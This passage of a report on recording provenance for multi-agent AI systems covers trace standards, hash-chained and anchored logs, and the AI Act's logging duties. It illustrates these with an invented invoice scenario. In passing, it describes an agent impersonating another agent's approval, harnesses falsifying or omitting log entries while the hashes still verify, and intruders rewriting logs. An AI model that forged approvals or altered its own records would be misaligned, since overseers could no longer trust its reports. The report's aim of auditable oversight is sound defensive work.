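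The usual starting point is PROV, a standard that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013. W3C's *PROV-DM* describes provenance in terms of entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing, such as a message or a file. An activity is a process that uses or produces things, such as one turn by Biller. In PROV, an agent is whoever or whatever bears responsibility, which can be a person, an organisation or a program.

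Standard relations connect the three. If we call Biller's turn b6, a PROV record of m6 could contain these statements:

| Relation | Statement | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| used | b6 → m2, m3, m4 | These messages went into the turn |
| wasGeneratedBy | m6 → b6 | The turn produced m6 |
| wasAssociatedWith | b6 → Biller | Biller carried out the turn |
| wasDerivedFrom | m6 → m2 | Something in m6 came from m2 |

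The program that runs Biller can fill in the first three rows without interpreting the messages, but it can't fill in the last row, which is the one an investigator wants. For that row, either Biller has to declare its source, as the agents do in GraphTracer, or somebody has to infer the link. Storing an inferred link in a standard format doesn't make it more reliable.

The PROV term "used" is also easy to misread. Systems that apply PROV to AI agents put this label on everything in the model's prompt, so it records what this report calls exposure.

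Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025) built PROV-AGENT, a system that records these links as agents run. A programmer adds one line above each tool and a wrapper around the model. The system then stores every prompt, response, model setting, tool input and tool output, with the relations between them. They demonstrated it on a planned workflow for a metal 3D printer, in which a model chooses the settings for each layer from a list of scored options. If the choice for layer 2 looks wrong, a user can trace it back to the prompt and the sensor data, or forward to the later layers it affected. The demonstration shows that such queries are possible but doesn't measure how often they find the real cause of an error.

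*Agent libOS* (2026), another system that stores links, explicitly describes them as structural relations between records and makes no claim that the content of one record caused another.

### Parent identifiers

Large websites had a related problem long before AI agents, because one click can set off work in dozens of programs, each with its own log. Distributed tracing solved this by recording three identifiers for each operation: its own, its parent's, and a trace identifier shared by the whole job. Anyone can then rebuild the tree of operations from the separate logs.

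OpenTelemetry, an open standard for these records, has been expanding to cover agents. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines fields for an agent's identifier, name and version, the conversation it is taking part in, and the model and its settings. The field for the chat history that the model received is "opt-in", so a default set-up may leave out these inputs. They show what the agent was exposed to, and they made failures easier to attribute in Chen and colleagues' tests.

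The conventions are also unfinished. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that they moved to their own repository in June 2026, and that by 21 August they were still labeled "Development" and had no official release.

Krishnachaitanyakc's April 2026 proposal, *Add gen_ai.agent.invocation.trigger attribute to invoke_agent spans*, points out that when agent B's operation sits inside agent A's, the parent identifier shows only that B ran while A was running. A may have delegated work to B, or B may have started for an unrelated reason. The proposal would add a field to record whether another agent triggered the run.

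Even with that field, the tree would miss the most important link in the invoice log, the one between Tax and Biller. If Planner called Tax, Prices and Biller in turn, all three operations would have Planner's operation as their parent, but nothing would connect them to each other. OpenTelemetry allows extra links between operations, but a programmer has to add them.

The identifiers also get lost on a shared board. They pass from one program to the next only if each program copies them, and an agent that reads a note and acts on it an hour later normally has no identifier to copy. For example, the folder names that OpenAI's agents used as messages in July 2026 were just text, with no identifier attached.

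### Identifiers in messages between agents

Agents from different companies need a common message format, and the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol is one attempt to provide it. A2A is meant for agents that cooperate without access to each other's internal state, so a customer's agent wouldn't normally see Biller's input.

Google Cloud's *REST Resource* lists the fields of an A2A message, which include identifiers for the message, the conversation and the task, as well as a list of other tasks that the message refers to. An agent that answers a request must give the conversation's identifier, but the requester may leave out both the conversation and task identifiers. Listing other tasks loads their earlier conversations into the current turn, according to the documentation of MuleSoft, a software company.

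A2A messages have no field for the message being answered. If "Noted." (m5) had been sent as an A2A message, its record would show the conversation and perhaps the task, but m3 and m4 could both belong to that task, so the record might not show which one m5 answered. Email has had an "in reply to" field for more than forty years, and adding one to A2A would take only a few bytes per message. The field would record which message the sender said it was answering, which is still better than a guess from the wording.

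The June 2026 survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* found no common format for recording what AI agents do. Few existing formats cover tool calls, memory, messages between agents and changes in the outside world together.

### A full record of m6

Suppose the program running the invoice group had stored everything described so far. Its record for m6 might look like this (the entries are invented, like the log).

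| Field | Entry for m6 | What it establishes, if accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Trace identifier | order-7 | m6 belongs to the same job as m1 |
| Parent | Planner's call to Biller | That call started Biller's turn |
| Saved input | Biller's instructions and m1 to m5, in full | Biller was exposed to m3 |
| Declared reply | m1 | Biller presented m6 as an answer to m1 |
| Declared sources | m2, m4 | Biller stated that it had used these |
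| Tool call | Send invoice, £480, "ok" | Biller's program reported sending it |
| Mail server's own log | Invoice delivered at 10:02 | An invoice left the building |

The saved input shows that Law's correction reached Biller, which was unclear from the bare log. The fault therefore isn't in the controlling program.

No row establishes influence, but the saved input provides most of the starting point for a counterfactual rerun. A record like this therefore makes it possible to test for influence, which the seven-line log did not.

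The last two rows are different kinds of evidence, though they look alike. Wong and Chen (2026), in *ExecWeave*, separate what an agent's software reported from what the machine observed. A command may be logged without having run, and a record of a process contacting a server doesn't show which agent initiated the contact. Matching the two kinds of record by time alone is risky when several agents are active at once. Their system links a command to a process only if exactly one observed process fits, and otherwise leaves the link out. Their tests showed that this can still produce a false link, because the right process may be missing from the record while a wrong one fits. They argue that, for accountability, a false link can be worse than an admitted gap, because one agent is blamed for what another did.

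### Dependency explosion

Investigators of computer break-ins have for years collected provenance, or records of which process read or wrote which file, and they soon had too much of it. A web browser may run for days, reading thousands of inputs and writing hundreds of outputs. The records don't show which input led to which output, so a cautious investigator has to treat every output as depending on everything the browser had read before. *HADES* (2024) describes the result, known as dependency explosion, as large numbers of false dependencies in an extremely dense graph.

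In one data-theft case in *SPARSE* (2024), tracing back from the suspicious event gave about 200,000 links, and the system kept about 27 of them. *A Benign Activity Extraction Method for Malignant Activity Identification using Data Provenance* (2025) mentions graphs with over a million links and cites a survey of technical managers who thought an analyst should ideally get 10 to 100 links.

An agent with a long context is in the same position as the browser. If each new message has all the earlier ones in its input, a log of $n$ messages contains

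$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

exposure links. That is 21 for the invoice log and 499,500 for a log of a thousand messages. If each message really drew on three earlier ones, only about 3,000 of those half a million links would be real dependencies, or 0.6%. The 3D printer has a version of this problem too, because each layer's decision is an input to the next. The full history of layer 1,000 includes every decision before it.

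One remedy is to divide the long-running process into smaller units of work. *ProPatrol* (2018) does this for a browser by treating each address that the user enters as a separate unit, so that a download depends on one page instead of a week of browsing. Agents are harder to divide, since a figure from the first message may turn up in the last. But whoever designs the system can do some of the dividing in advance, by starting a fresh context for each subtask and passing in only the messages it needs. If Biller's input had contained just m2 and m4, the saved input would have come close to a dependency graph. (It would also have left out the correction.)

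According to *Threat Detection and Investigation with System-level Provenance Graphs* (2020), a survey of this field, such methods only reduce the problem, and the real solution is finer-grained recording. For an ordinary program, that can mean tracking each piece of data through the code. I doubt this would work for a language model. The model computes each word from its whole context, so even a perfect record of the computation would link each word to everything in that context.

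### How hashes and signatures protect a log

Anyone who relies on stored links needs to know that nobody has changed them since they were recorded. The basic tool for checking this is a hash function $H$, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. Changing one character changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same fingerprint.

A hash chain links the entries of a log through their fingerprints. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that controls which tools agents may use, each entry $e_i$ gets a hash computed from the previous hash, the entry's number and its content:

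$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, i \,\|\, e_i),$$

where $\|$ means joining the pieces end to end. Suppose somebody later changes m3 from "25%" to "20%". The stored $h_3$ no longer matches the text. If they replace $h_3$, then $h_4$ is wrong, because it was computed from the old $h_3$, and so on to the end of the log.

A person who controls the whole log can recompute every hash from $h_3$ onwards. The chain is then consistent again, and the log alone contains no trace of the change. To make such changes detectable, the operator regularly gives the latest hash to someone outside, a step called anchoring. An auditor who received the original $h_7$ would see that it no longer matches the one in the log.

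In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested these layers separately on a simulated log of 10,000 events. They edited and deleted entries at ten positions, and the chain alone revealed nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed changes to the final entry because there is no later entry to check it against. Sealing the log in batches of 100 revealed those changes too. To seal a batch, the system hashes the entries in pairs, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until one hash is left. With this structure, called a Merkle tree, an auditor needs only about seven other hashes to check that an entry was in a batch of 100, and doesn't have to see the other entries. Only anchoring made it possible to detect two complete but conflicting versions of the log, one for each side of a dispute.

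Signatures, which some of the agents on OpenAI's board used, address a different risk, impersonation. If Checker's messages had required a signature, Biller couldn't have posted "Approved." under Checker's name without Checker's private key.

| Safeguard | What it reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hash chain | A changed or deleted entry in the middle | A change to the last entry, or a complete rewrite |
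| Chain with an outside anchor | A rewrite of anything before the anchor | Changes to entries since the last anchor |
| Signature | An entry under a false name | A stolen key, or a false entry by the real sender |
| Append-only storage | Nothing by itself, but it blocks changes | An operator who controls the storage |

These ideas are well established. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces them back through decades of work on timestamps and audit logs. It cites Certificate Transparency, a public append-only log of the certificates websites use to prove their identity, as an internet-scale example.

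### Records that were false when written

All these safeguards protect an entry only once it is written, so they don't help if an entry was false from the start or was never written.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, demonstrated this with aider, a coding agent. An agent's record normally comes from its harness, the software that passes messages between the model and its tools. The researchers added a hash chain to aider's harness, then altered it to falsify its record. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced, yet the chain verified in all 28 runs.

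Such gaps also occur by accident. When a model sent several tool calls in one reply, SWE-agent's harness rejected the reply and recorded neither it nor the rejection. For this or one other reason, 19 of 28 runs with one model had missing entries, and all 19 records looked complete. Careful reading doesn't help much. The AI reader best at telling altered records from clean ones flagged 49% of 115 records with one careful alteration each, and 5% of the clean originals. A panel of people flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals.

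Having the test environment keep a separate record did help. In Dai and colleagues' setup, it logged everything that passed between the harness and the model in its own ledger, and a program compared this ledger with the harness's record. The comparison revealed both omitted entries, which appeared only in the ledger, and made-up entries, which appeared only in the harness's record. On runs for which they had fixed every rule in advance, the program caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined keeps a record that an outsider can check in this way.

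A second writer has to record at the right point. If an agent falsifies a command's output on its own computer, before the harness receives it, a ledger of the traffic between harness and model will contain the same false output. Messages that bypass both writers appear in neither record. And if Tax reports an outdated rate of 20% in good faith, every copy will contain that rate.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, distinguishes the evidence needed to refute a claim about agents from the evidence needed to support it. Suppose the seller requires a person to approve every invoice and claims that its agents followed this rule all month. One invoice that the mail server delivered, with no approval in a complete approval log, would refute the claim. To support the claim, an auditor needs an independent record that would have shown any violation, because an agent's own log looks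 the same whether nothing was wrong or something is missing. Zhao also separates a confirmation that an agent's interface logged from a permission that a separate server issued for a particular recipient and file, and Checker's "Approved." is at best a logged confirmation.

### Who should hold the log and the keys

The agent shouldn't hold its own signing key or have permission to edit the log. In *aiAuthZ*, the software that runs the agent holds no keys. But moving the log to another computer in the same company protects it only from the agent. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that an append-only log within the operator's own systems still requires outsiders to trust the operator.

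Where the anchor should be kept depends on who might dispute the log. Bindschaedler and colleagues think a hash chain on storage that can't be overwritten is enough for a company's internal audits. They say two companies that have agreed on an auditor can use a shared log or a timestamping service, and they recommend a public blockchain only where the parties have no intermediary they both trust. Anchors also have to be frequent, because an intruder who takes over the computer can rewrite any entries made since the last anchor and write false ones from then on. With one event per second and an anchor every 100 events, the intruder could rewrite up to 100 seconds of the log.

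The company that serves the model is an obvious candidate to keep the second record. In one set of Dai and colleagues' runs, the provider's stored copy of each call matched the ledger byte for byte. Such a copy doesn't help when the provider is itself under investigation, as OpenAI was in July.

### Costs

The cryptography needs little time or storage. Bindschaedler and colleagues' full system took a median of 48 millionths of a second per event and used 512 bytes of storage, compared with 272 bytes for a plain log. Anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost about $2.30 on a secondary network built on Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself, at the fees they assumed.

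Saving every input in full can take much more storage than saving only the messages. In a run of 1,000 messages of 500 bytes each, where every step sees all the earlier messages, the inputs take about 250 megabytes, compared with half a megabyte for the messages alone. Storing each message once and recording only what entered or left the input at each step avoids most of the extra storage.

Monitoring the machine as well as the agent adds even more overhead. With Wong and Chen's portable collector, three test workloads took between 62% and 409% longer. Because the collector takes samples at intervals, it can still miss short events.

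OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) reports that adding the right records to each new agent framework also takes substantial engineering work. It describes an experiment in having a team of agents do much of this work, with engineers reviewing the result.

Nobody seems to have measured how much recording complete inputs compromises privacy and trade secrets, which may be what holds companies back most. A complete input can contain customers' letters, passwords and a company's private instructions. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event under its own key, so a company can show an auditor some events without revealing the rest. They leave out the model's reasoning, partly because providers may forbid customers to log it. This is a serious loss for investigators, since METR learned a lot from the agents' reasoning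 in July. *aiAuthZ* erases the content of old personal data but keeps the hashes, so the chain can still be verified, though a link to an erased message proves only that a message existed.

Stored links also save work later. In one of Bindschaedler and colleagues' simulated incidents, an investigator wanted to know whether another agent had delegated a destructive action. Searching a plain log for the word "delegation" returned 13 events, one of them relevant. With a stored link to the parent event in the other agent's log, the query returned only the relevant event.

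### What the law requires

The broadest logging duty is in the European Union's AI Act. Article 12, as Zhao quotes it, requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. The duty applies from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, companies that supply or use such systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months. An agent that sends invoices would probably not count as high-risk.

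"New York RAISE Act" (The Paypers, November 2026) summarises two American state laws that require AI developers to report safety incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large developers of frontier models 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act will give those with over $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours, starting on 1 January 2027. An SB 53 report must include the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model.

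None of the three laws requires anyone to keep links between agents. Article 12 comes closest in its rules for remote biometric identification, which require the log to include the input data that led to a match. For other high-risk systems, as Zhao points out, the article doesn't specify which records would settle a given claim. A company could therefore log every message its agents sent, keep the log for the full six months, and still be unable to show whether Biller received the correction.

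Draft technical standards go a little further, though they create no legal duty. One from the Internet Engineering Task Force requires tamper-evident records of what agents do. Its minimum fields include the action an agent requested but not its details, so the entry for m6 could read "send invoice" and leave out the £480.
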